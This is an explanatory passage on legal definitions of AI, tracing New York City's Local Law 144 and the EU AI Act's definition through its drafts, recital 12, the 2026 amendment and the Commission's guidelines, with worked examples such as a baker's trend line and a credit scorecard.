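A machine-learning definition also covers software that hardly anyone wants to regulate. Suppose a baker enters a year's sales and temperatures into a spreadsheet and uses it to draw a trend line. The spreadsheet fits the line by least squares, a method in print by 1805. The line shows that the shop sells about 300 loaves on a day at 10°C and four fewer for each extra degree, and the baker uses this to decide how many to bake. The draft clause covers the spreadsheet because an automated procedure has derived part of a rule from data.

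Grady (2023), in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral*, objects that a broad definition of AI penalises technologies that pose no new risks, but a machine-learning definition can do the same. Lawmakers could exempt regression from such a definition by name, but that would also exempt a lender that used regression to reject thousands of applicants. Renda and Engler point out that a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to someone who gets no explanation.

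The baker and the lender differ in what they use the system for, so a list of high-risk uses like the AI Act's is a better way to separate them. Renda and Engler cite a Commission estimate that fewer than 10% of AI systems would be high-risk under the Act. They admit that the list might include trivial applications if its categories are too wide. To reduce this problem, they suggest that an EU office work with each sector's regulators to specify which techniques and applications count as high-risk there.

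Even with a list of uses, a company with hundreds of forecasting spreadsheets may still have to go through them to find any that affect people. The list helps only if the duties depend on it. If a law required the owner of every machine-learning system to register it, the baker would have to register the spreadsheet.

### Hybrid systems

Real products often combine learned models with hand-written rules. Renda and Engler warn that under a narrow definition, a company might have to assess only the learned part. Assessing that part alone can hide the cause of a harm.

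A hypothetical hiring program screens applicants in two stages. A hand-written rule first rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months in their employment history. A learned model then ranks the remaining applicants, and the employer interviews the top 10%. 500 women and 500 men apply, and more of the women than the men have taken time off to care for children.

| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
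|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| Left after the employment-gap rule | 250 | 350 | |
| Interviewed | 25 | 35 | |
| Selection rate, learned model only | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Selection rate, whole program | 5% | 7% | 0.71 |

An auditor who tests only the model finds that it treats women and men equally. Testing the whole program gives a ratio of 0.71, and the hand-written rule causes the entire difference. US employment agencies use a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

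Testing a model alone can also overstate the errors of the whole system. If a bank has a rule that sends every refusal by its model to a loan officer for a second look, the test would exaggerate how many customers the bank wrongly turns away.

Covering the whole system solves both problems, but the employment-gap rule then comes under the law only when a company sells it together with a learned model. A company could keep the rule outside the law by selling it separately. The whole-system approach can also cover too much. A payroll program's wage calculation should not count as machine learning just because the program's help page has a learned search function. A drafter can prevent this by covering a system only if its learned part affects the output the law regulates. The audit should then cover everything that leads to that output, including the hand-written steps.

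### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, defines the tools it covers by both their technique and their use. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

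The New York City Administrative Code defines an automated employment decision tool as a "computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition excludes tools that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, such as junk e-mail filters.

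"Data analytics" could describe almost any calculation, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the list of techniques by rule. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* describes an earlier draft with three conditions. The technique had to generate a prediction or classification. It also had to be one where "a computer at least in part identifies the inputs", their relative importance and other parameters, to make the result more accurate. Finally, the developers had to refine the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or training and testing data, that is, by checking the model on data they did not use to fit it.

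The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection dropped the last condition from the final rule in April 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023). The department says in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) that it changed the definition "to expand its scope". The change was sensible because, under the draft, developers careless enough never to test a model on fresh data could have argued that the law did not apply to them.

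The final rule is close to a machine-learning definition. It covers a program that learns how much weight to give to test scores and years of experience, but not a filter for which a recruiter wrote every condition, such as the employment-gap rule on its own. The final rule joins inputs, importance and parameters with "and", which creates an ambiguity that "or" would have avoided. A strict reading might exclude a regression whose designers picked the inputs and left only the weights to the computer. The words "at least in part" and the department's aim of widening the scope both support the broader reading.

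The rule on use is much narrower. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, an output substantially assists or replaces a decision in only three situations:

- the employer relies on it alone;
- the employer gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer bases 40% of an applicant's marks on a learned score, 40% on an interview and 20% on references. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the tool falls outside the law, provided the employer doesn't also use the score to overrule other conclusions. If the employer raises the score's share to 41% and lowers the interview's to 39%, the law applies. The software is identical in both cases, and applicants probably wouldn't notice the difference.

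### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and transparency notices from 13 (3.3%). The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these results, since an employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope.

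In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself.

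There are therefore at least four possible reasons why the other 373 employers in the 2024 study had no published audit.

| Possible reason | Relevant part of the law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | None | The study could not tell from outside |
| People wrote all of the tool's rules | Definition of the technique | No count of such tools |
| The tool's output does not carry enough weight | "Substantially assist or replace" | No count, but employers have wide discretion to decide this themselves |
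| The employer is covered and ignores the law | Enforcement | 17 potential violations in the Comptroller's review, against one found by the city |

The evidence is clearest for weak enforcement. The Comptroller's staff would not have recorded a potential violation unless they thought the law might apply, so a narrow definition does not explain why the city missed those 17 instances. But the review covered only 32 companies, so we can't infer from it how many of the 373 employers broke the law.

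The condition on use probably matters too. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the low numbers were unsurprising because employers have so much discretion. Employers also have a reason to use that discretion, since publishing a poor result may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. An employer can avoid publishing anything by deciding that its score is only a minor factor.

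The definition of the technique probably explains less. It covers most forms of statistics as well as machine learning, and the city widened it before enforcement began. But it leaves out purely hand-written filters, and neither the study nor the audit shows how many New York employers use them to reject people. The 18 audit reports therefore don't prove that machine-learning definitions fail.

The city could get better evidence by requiring a short form from every employer that screens applicants with software. Employers would state whether a computer set any of the tool's inputs or weights, how much the output counts in the final decision, and why they think the law does or does not apply. Inspectors could then check a sample of the employers that say they are exempt.

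## How the European Union moved from a list of techniques to the word "infers"

Like New York's law on hiring tools, the first draft of the EU's AI Act limited its scope by both technique and use. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published that draft on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each wrote their own version with a different definition of an AI system. The definition changed again in the political agreement that the three institutions reached on 8 December 2023.

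Three programs are useful for comparing the drafts. A payroll program calculates overtime from rules its programmers wrote. MYCIN, an expert system from 1972, diagnosed patients from blood tests using rules its developers took from doctors. A lender's regression estimates the chance that an applicant will default, using weights a computer fitted to past loans.

### The techniques in Annex I

The Commission defined an AI system as "software" that developers had built with at least one technique from a list in Annex I. The software also had to be able to produce outputs, such as predictions, decisions or content, for "human-defined objectives". Apart from the list, much of this wording resembled the OECD's 2019 definition. *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, as the Commission titled the annex, had three groups:

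- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including knowledge bases, symbolic reasoning and expert systems;
- (c) "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

MYCIN falls under group (b) and the lender's regression under group (c). The Commission could have updated the list without a new act of Parliament and Council. The law firm McCann FitzGerald thought the definition was so broad because the Commission wanted it to last (*Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*).

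Group (c) attracted the most criticism. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, a chapter based on evidence to French and German parliamentary committees in May 2021, points out that any program that computes a mean uses a statistical procedure. A payroll program that averages an employee's weekly hours to calculate holiday pay would therefore be AI. Glauner concludes that the definition covers almost all existing and future software. The definition also excludes AI built entirely in hardware, which is not "software".

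*The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024), a history of the definition, describes the responses to the consultation on the proposal. Intel, IBM and the trade association DigitalEurope considered the proposed definition too broad. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch considered it too narrow and wanted the law to cover automated decision-making in general. Some academics suggested that a law this broad should be called something like a "Software Act".

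### Whether the list of uses was enough

The usual reply to Glauner's objection is that the list of high-risk uses did most to limit the proposal's reach, as it does for the final Act. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the proposal as combining a broad definition with defined categories of use. The payroll program might have counted as AI, but calculating holiday pay was not on the list of high-risk uses, so its maker would have had few duties or none. Glauner's warning that every company using software would face "unforeseeable risks" therefore goes too far.

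But a list of uses narrows the law only by field, and within a listed field the Commission's definition still covered very simple software. University admission, for example, was on the high-risk list. If a university ranked applicants by their average exam mark in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet could have counted as a high-risk AI system, which would have needed technical documentation and an entry in an EU database.

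Bryson, who would attach duties to the effect of a decision, might welcome that result. Glauner wants much less regulation than Bryson but also suggests naming the dangerous uses without referring to AI at all, so the list of techniques adds little on either view.

According to Trincado Castán, the definition also matters, even when a list of uses follows it, because other laws may borrow it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI that took its definition from the AI Act. A definition that works in the AI Act because of the high-risk list could be far too broad in a law without one.

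### Slovenia's draft of 2021

Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021. In October, the member states' telecoms ministers asked for more work on the scope and definitions, according to the progress report *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). Eighteen governments sent written comments. On 29 November, the presidency circulated a compromise text with the same title (Council of the EU, 2021).

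The compromise kept a revised Annex I but added a test of what the system does. AI systems had to be able to "infer the way to achieve" human-defined objectives "through learning, reasoning or modelling". *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* (Malgieri and Tiani, 2021) describes the change as a narrowing. The presidency wanted to exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI. That aim is somewhat circular, because a definition is supposed to settle what counts as AI.

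Slovenia later explained that the three terms came from a diagram by an OECD expert group. Learning means constructing a model of the problem, modelling means refining it for a particular application, and reasoning means using it to reach conclusions. By these definitions, MYCIN reasons and the lender's regression learns. The terms were not meant to cover the payroll program, although its maker's opponents could argue that applying an overtime rule is a simple form of reasoning.

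### The Council's position of 2022

The Czech presidency deleted Annex I in the second half of 2022 and put two of its three groups of techniques into the definition. A system now had to infer how to achieve its objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". It also needed "elements of autonomy", and its objectives no longer had to be human-defined.

Slovenia objected in a working paper, *Slovenia non-paper on AI system definition* (2022), which the Council of the EU circulated. The paper argues that all software has inputs and outputs, so only learning, modelling and reasoning set AI apart. It warns that the Czech wording could leave out programs that search for a good answer when calculating the perfect one would take too long, as well as genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by a process modelled on evolution.

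Slovenia also disagreed with a new sentence in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. The sentence excluded systems that use rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Slovenia replied that the old expert systems worked this way and were still AI, even if nobody wanted to regulate them. It preferred an accurate definition in Article 3 and an exemption in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The proposed exemption had two conditions:

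- people specified the system's model and hard-coded it before release, instead of having a program learn it from data;
- the system does not use computational methods, such as search or statistics, to produce outputs that nobody had programmed in advance.

MYCIN would probably have counted as AI but been exempt. The route planner with typed-in probabilities meets the first condition but arguably fails the second, since it searches for a route each time someone uses it, so the Act would have covered it. Exempting systems this way separates scope from definition, as Schuett recommends, and would have put the exclusion in a binding article. However, Slovenia's draft definition required "learning, modelling and reasoning", with "and" instead of the "or" of 2021, so a strict reader might conclude that an expert system that never learns was not AI.

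The Council kept the Czech approach in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU press release, 2022). SCL's legal news report *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes the definition as narrower than the Commission's.

The Council's definition was less narrow than it looked. Trincado Castán found that two further recitals, explaining the two remaining groups, named logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation, so the Council had moved most of group (c) instead of removing it. Trincado Castán thinks these methods counted only when developers used them to build a machine-learning or logic-based system. That would exclude a program that only averages hours, but a lender's logistic regression was probably still covered.

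### The Parliament's return to OECD wording

The Parliament could have chosen a machine-learning definition. In March 2022 a draft opinion for its Legal Affairs Committee proposed to cover machine learning and "optimization approaches" but leave out logic- and knowledge-based systems, which would have excluded MYCIN. The argument was close to Grady's, that only learned systems cause the problems the Act was meant to address.

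The position that the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 named no technique. It covered any machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that can generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The Parliament wanted to match the work of international organisations, chiefly the OECD, so that companies would face similar definitions in different countries.

The Parliament replaced "human-defined" because a system can have goals that nobody stated. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had given the example of a self-driving car whose explicit objective is to drive from A to B and whose implicit objectives include not killing pedestrians. According to Trincado Castán, the philosopher Luciano Floridi considered the change a mistake because it invites science-fiction scenarios in which machines have objectives of their own.

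A more practical problem was that the Parliament's article did not mention inference. Its recital called for a definition based on AI's "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities", but the article included none of these. Only autonomy was left to exclude ordinary software, and a payroll program that runs overnight has some autonomy. The Parliament also left out the Council's sentence on rules that people write. Its draft probably covered the payroll program more easily than any other draft did.

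The Parliament also removed "content" from the list of outputs and explained in a recital that content counts as a "prediction". Few people would call a generated picture a prediction, and the final Act restored "content" to the article.

### The final definition

The final Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023, but the influence went both ways. "Infers" had appeared in the Council's drafts, "explicit or implicit objectives" in the Parliament's, and "content" in the Commission's, all before the OECD adopted them.

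The wording in the table comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the current Act. The table applies each element to the payroll program.

| Words in Article 3(1) | Does the payroll program satisfy them? |
|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Yes, it runs on a computer |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Probably, since it can process a month's wages with nobody present |
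| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It does not have to, because of the word "may" |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, to pay each employee the right amount |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Only if applying a written rule counts as inferring |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Probably, and "such as" leaves the list open |
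| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes, it can trigger a bank transfer |

Ordinary software can satisfy every element of the definition except inference. If "infers" meant only turning inputs into outputs, the EU's final definition would be at least as broad as its original one.

### The meaning of "infers"

The Council introduced the word "infers" without defining it. Trincado Castán searched the Council's recitals and explanatory documents and found no explanation for including it. A technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, which fits MYCIN better than a neural network.

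The negotiators therefore added a long explanation, which became recital 12 of the Act. The text, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, gives the capability to infer two meanings. One is the process of obtaining outputs, which happens when a system is in use. The other is a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which is how a system acquires the rule it applies.

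The first meaning excludes almost nothing, since a payroll program also obtains outputs. The second excludes the payroll program and covers the lender's regression, because a computer derived the weights from past loans. It does not obviously cover MYCIN, whose developers entered the rules by hand. A court that required both meanings would have trouble with the recital's next sentence, which includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches that work from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved" among the techniques that enable inference.

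Recital 12 also keeps a version of the Council's exclusion for systems based on rules that only people defined, which, read literally, would exclude MYCIN too. The best way to reconcile the two passages is to look at what people wrote into each program. Payroll programmers specify which operation to carry out in each situation. MYCIN's developers encoded medical knowledge, and the program worked out which pieces applied to a patient and combined them into a diagnosis. This distinction is sensible but one of degree, because a payroll program with hundreds of interacting rules on tax, overtime and sick leave can also produce results that no programmer foresaw.

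Trincado Castán suggests that ordinary software processes data according to its programmed rules, whereas AI uses a model to reason about how to reach a goal. Trincado Castán's example of ordinary software, the statistics package SPSS, is doubtful. When a lender uses SPSS to fit a regression, it derives a model from data, which is what the second meaning describes. One could reply that SPSS is only a tool and that any AI system here is the scoring program the lender builds with the result. That would save the example but leave open whether the scoring program is AI.

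The recital helps to interpret the article but has no independent legal force, so it cannot settle such cases by itself. The European Commission has issued guidelines on the definition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

### Neither agents nor machine learning alone

Recital 12 names machine learning first, and most systems that companies now worry about will qualify on that basis. But a system can also qualify through logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so the Act's definition is not limited to machine learning. The Legal Affairs Committee's draft would have removed that second option. A lawyer arguing that the Act does not cover MYCIN would have to explain why the legislators kept that option.

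The Act does not adopt Russell and Norvig's definition either. Recital 12 excludes an ordinary thermostat because of where its rule came from, which does not matter under the textbook's definition.

Trincado Castán points out that the techniques enabling inference "include" the two named families, which suggests that the families are only examples. A system built another way could therefore qualify if it goes beyond "basic data processing". This makes the Act harder to evade than Annex I but less predictable, because a developer can no longer check a product against a list.

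| Version | Payroll program | MYCIN | Lender's regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Yes, if it calculates an average | Yes, Annex I names expert systems | Yes, as a statistical approach |
| Council presidency, November 2021 | Meant to be excluded | Yes, by reasoning | Probably, by learning |
| Legal Affairs Committee draft, March 2022 | No | No | Probably, if regression counts as machine learning |
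| Council, December 2022 | No, people wrote all its rules | Probably, despite the same exclusion | Probably, if logistic |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Arguably, on the words of the article | Yes | Yes |
| Final Act, 2024 | No | Probably | Arguable, depending on how much "infers" requires |

The entries for the regression are the least certain, although credit scoring is a common high-risk use. After three years of drafting, the definition fairly clearly no longer covers the averaging spreadsheet, but it is still unclear whether it covers ordinary statistics.

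### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its definition of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026, changes only the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and adds two definitions of company size. The Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

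The term "safety component" helps determine which AI systems inside regulated products are high-risk. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or better performance. In a lift, for example, software that detects a person in the doorway has a safety function, but software that predicts busy floors to shorten waiting times does not.

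The provider determines the intended purpose, so a manufacturer might try to describe a safety feature as a convenience. The definition limits this by also covering any component whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. If a fault in the waiting-time software could make the lift move with its doors open, the software would still be a safety component.

The amendment also sets exact dates for the postponed high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European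 standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the required standards by the time of the update.

Another change will move most regulation of AI in machinery from the Act to the EU's machinery law, which must gain equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

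Two smaller changes affect every AI system. Companies that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, but must still take measures to support it. Under a new Article 4a, they may also process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. A city that scores permit applications with a regression might therefore want its program to count as AI, so that it could use such data to check whether the scores are fair.

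## How to decide whether a particular system is covered

A city that wants to know whether its permit-scoring regression is an AI system has to begin with the European Commission's guidelines on Article 3(1), which the Commission published on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted on 29 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies. According to the Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), they will change as new questions and uses arise. They had not changed by May 2026, when the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still referred readers to the 2025 text.

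The European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and considers an exhaustive list of AI systems impossible. Its guidelines instead divide the definition into seven elements and describe four groups of systems that fall outside it.

### The seven elements

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and biological systems that can compute | Procedures that people carry out without a machine |
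| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | The system may change its behaviour while in use | Nothing, because this element is optional |
| Objectives | Goals that developers state, or that one can deduce from the system's behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Inference | The system derives a way to produce outputs through AI techniques | Most ordinary software |
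| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions | Very little |
| Influence on an environment | The system has an effect on physical objects or digital spaces | Very little |

The Commission requires autonomy, but a system can meet this condition even if a person types in every input. The system must generate the output by itself, without a human having "explicitly and exactly specified" the result. Maximilian Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven point out that this phrase has two possible readings. If it excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, the autonomy condition duplicates the inference requirement. Otherwise autonomy means little more than automation, so a payroll program meets the condition.

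Making adaptiveness optional matters in practice. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. None of the banks let its models keep learning after deployment.

For inference, the guidelines distinguish the phase in which developers build a system from the phase in which people use it, and an element of the definition does not have to be present in both. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to the building phase. A language model with frozen parameters therefore qualifies, because it derived its way of producing text during training.

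### Applying the test

The Commission prescribes no order for these questions, but the following one saves work.

1. Describe the whole system, from the data or knowledge the developers started with to the output people use.
2. Check that the system produces the output without a person controlling it by hand. Almost all software passes.
3. Find out where the rule behind the output came from. If a computer derived any of it from data, the developers used machine learning. If people encoded knowledge and the program draws conclusions from it, they used a logic- or knowledge-based approach. If people specified every operation, the system is outside the definition.
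4. Compare the system with the four excluded groups.
5. Record the answer and the reasons for it. If the system is AI, go on to the Act's rules on particular uses.

The payroll program fails the third step. A spam filter trained on labelled e-mails passes every step. Most difficult cases arise at the fourth step.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, providers then assess for themselves whether an AI system is high-risk. National authorities supervise them, and providers can ask those authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk questions.

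### The four excluded groups

The guidelines describe the excluded groups mainly through examples:

- **Systems that improve mathematical optimisation.** Some weather simulations use machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds, which makes the calculation faster. Satellite operators use it to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth.
- **Basic data processing.** This covers software that follows fixed instructions, and also software that only describes data. A sales dashboard belongs here if it shows totals and trends but does not recommend which products to promote.
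- **Classical heuristics.** These are rules of thumb for finding a good solution when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program that uses a method called minimax.
- **Simple prediction systems.** A program might forecast that a share price will equal its historical average, or that a customer's complaint will take as long to resolve as the average past complaint.

The exclusion of the first group is surprising because its examples learn from data, so the machine-learning clause drafted earlier would cover them. The Commission leaves them out on the grounds that their adjustments improve computing performance and do not change a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". This makes sense for the cloud example but is less convincing for the satellite example, since allocating bandwidth means deciding who gets it.

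The trend line that the baker uses to decide how many loaves to bake probably belongs in the fourth group. The Commission counts forecasts of a shop's daily sales as "trivial predictors", although the forecasts in its examples are simple averages and the baker's line also accounts for temperature.

The guidelines introduce even these exclusions tentatively, saying that some systems with a narrow capacity to infer "may nevertheless fall outside" the definition.

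### Chess programs and medical expert systems

A minimax program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it searches one move and one reply ahead, and scores each position with a formula its programmers wrote. After move A, the opponent can reach positions worth +3 or −2 to the program. After move B, the opponent can reach positions worth +1 or 0. The program therefore rates A at −2 and B at 0, and it plays B.

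The minimax program chose move B by searching through possibilities and applying knowledge that people had encoded, without anyone telling it to play B in this position. This is close to how the Commission describes logic- and knowledge-based AI, and paragraph 39 of the guidelines lists "search and optimisation methods" among these approaches. Yet paragraph 48 excludes the program, apparently because it can assess positions without learning from data. The medical expert systems that paragraph 39 calls a prominent example of AI do not learn from data either.

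Whether a chess program is covered has little practical effect, but developers also use search with hand-written scoring to plan hospital shifts or deliveries. The route planner with typed-in probabilities is similarly hard to classify. Its maker could cite paragraph 48 to argue that it is an old-fashioned heuristic, and an opponent could cite paragraph 39 to argue that it is covered.

Paragraph 55 then mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without identifying them. It contrasts them with self-driving cars, which operate in far more complicated surroundings. MYCIN still looks like AI, because it is the kind of early expert system that paragraph 39 describes. A device that compares one blood value with a published threshold is probably not AI. But the maker of a diagnostic program with 40 rules gets no help in deciding whether the program is AI.

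The guidelines have a smaller inconsistency about sorting. Paragraph 39 lists it among the operations by which knowledge-based systems "reason", but paragraph 46 gives a database that sorts records as an example of basic data processing. A law firm's commentary, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), finds no obvious logic behind the choice of examples. It argues that the guidelines magnify recital 12's contradictions about rules defined only by people.

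### The sentence about regression

Paragraph 42 has caused the most trouble because banks commonly use logistic regression to score borrowers. It excludes systems that improve optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". According to the paragraph, these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

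This contradicts the Act's own explanation in recital 12 that a system's capacity to infer takes it beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling".

It is also unclear whether the paragraph excludes regression itself or systems that speed up old methods such as regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties takes the second view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It relies on paragraph 45, which distinguishes improvements in how a system runs from adjustments to its decision-making model. On this reading, the Act applies to a welfare office that uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for benefits, because the office is adjusting a decision-making model.

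Poretschkin and Naeven also object that developers fit nearly every machine-learning model, from a regression to a neural network, by minimising a loss function. This is a form of optimisation, so the use of optimisation cannot distinguish regression from the rest of machine learning. Fitting a regression also does not generally involve speeding up or approximating another optimisation method, so it is hard to see why paragraph 42 mentions regression.

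Lobbying may explain this. In December 2024, *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that banks wanted logistic regression excluded, but the Commission had told member states it considered such techniques AI. Two months later, *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the published guidelines excluded systems based on logistic regression. If the Commission changed its position that late, it may have added regression to a paragraph written for something else.

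ICCL's reading fits the recital better, though the banks probably hoped for the broader exclusion. A court would give more weight to the recital than to the guidelines, so a lender that relies on paragraph 42 takes a considerable risk.

### Old systems and weak systems

Paragraph 42 also suggests that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL calls this reasoning bizarre and considers the age of a system irrelevant. The guidelines do not apply the idea consistently, since they count the earliest medical expert systems as AI. Under this test, a product could also stop counting as AI after enough years on the market, even if its code never changed.

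There are good reasons to spare owners of old products from redesigning them, and the Act already does this separately. Under Article 111, many high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

Paragraph 49 excludes a system from the definition if a "basic statistical learning rule" could perform as well, even if the system uses machine learning. A provider therefore has to build the simple rule and compare the two. In the example of ten loans, the simplest rule is to approve everyone, which makes three mistakes. The learned cutoff of 0.40 makes only one, so it appears to be AI. But on next year's loans the cutoff might do no better than approving everyone, and its legal status would then depend on which data the bank used for the comparison.

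Under the performance test, a company that trains a large neural network badly could also argue that the network is not AI because an average would predict just as well. The Commission does not define "basic". If the term includes logistic regression, the exclusion could extend to much more complicated systems that perform about as well.

### Where the five levels put the boundary

Poretschkin and Naeven classify systems by how their developers built them, using five levels that run from rules fixed entirely by people (Level 0) to networks that find their own features (Level 4). This avoids the problems with classifying systems by age or performance.

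The differences between levels can be small. A standard clustering program that groups customers is at Level 1 if an analyst tells it to find five groups. It is at Level 2 if it picks the number of groups from the data, and at Level 3 if it builds a hierarchy of groups.

Level 3 has two parts. At Level 3a the result is explicit, such as a decision tree, which anyone can read as a series of questions. At Level 3b there is no written rule. For example, a nearest-neighbour program assesses a loan applicant by looking up the most similar past borrowers.

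Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that the Act's definition excludes Level 0, includes Levels 3 and 4, and is unclear about Levels 1 and 2. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 may fall outside the definition and Level 2 is an intermediate case. If fitting a formula to data counts as deriving a model from data, the boundary lies between Levels 0 and 1.

The scale's creators acknowledge that it does not cover logic- and knowledge-based systems. On a literal reading, MYCIN would be at Level 0 because people wrote all its rules, but it is probably AI under the Act. The levels are therefore useful for the regression problem but not for chess programs or expert systems.

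### Two ways to build a credit scorecard

To try out their scale, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same data. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income and past late payments, and adds them up. The data came from a public competition and described 150,000 borrowers, including whether each later fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. They left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, built the scorecards on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%.

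Both scorecards divide each feature into ranges and give each range a "weight of evidence":

WoE = ln(share of all good borrowers in the range / share of all defaulters in the range)

For example, the 105,000 borrowers in the training data included 7,018 defaulters. In one early version, the top income range contained 13.7% of the good borrowers but only 8.7% of the defaulters. Its weight of evidence is therefore ln(13.7 / 8.7) = 0.45, and a positive value means lower risk than average.

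For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree program chose the boundaries between ranges. It looked for cuts that most reduced entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of each outcome in the group. In the ten-loan example, three borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.88. A cut at 0.40 separates six borrowers who all repaid, with an entropy of 0, from four borrowers, three of whom defaulted, with an entropy of 0.81. The average weighted by group size is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32, so the cut reduces entropy by 0.56, more than any other single cut would.

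The researchers still required, for example, that each range contain at least 5% of borrowers and that, with a few exceptions, the risk move in one direction from range to range. A second automated procedure then added features one at a time, as long as each improved the scorecard's average precision by at least 0.002.

For the manual scorecard, the researchers studied tables of default rates and set the boundaries between ranges themselves, often at round numbers such as a monthly income of 3,000 or 5,000. They kept the features whose ranges separated good borrowers from defaulters well enough by a standard statistic.

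In both cases, a computer then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default as

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

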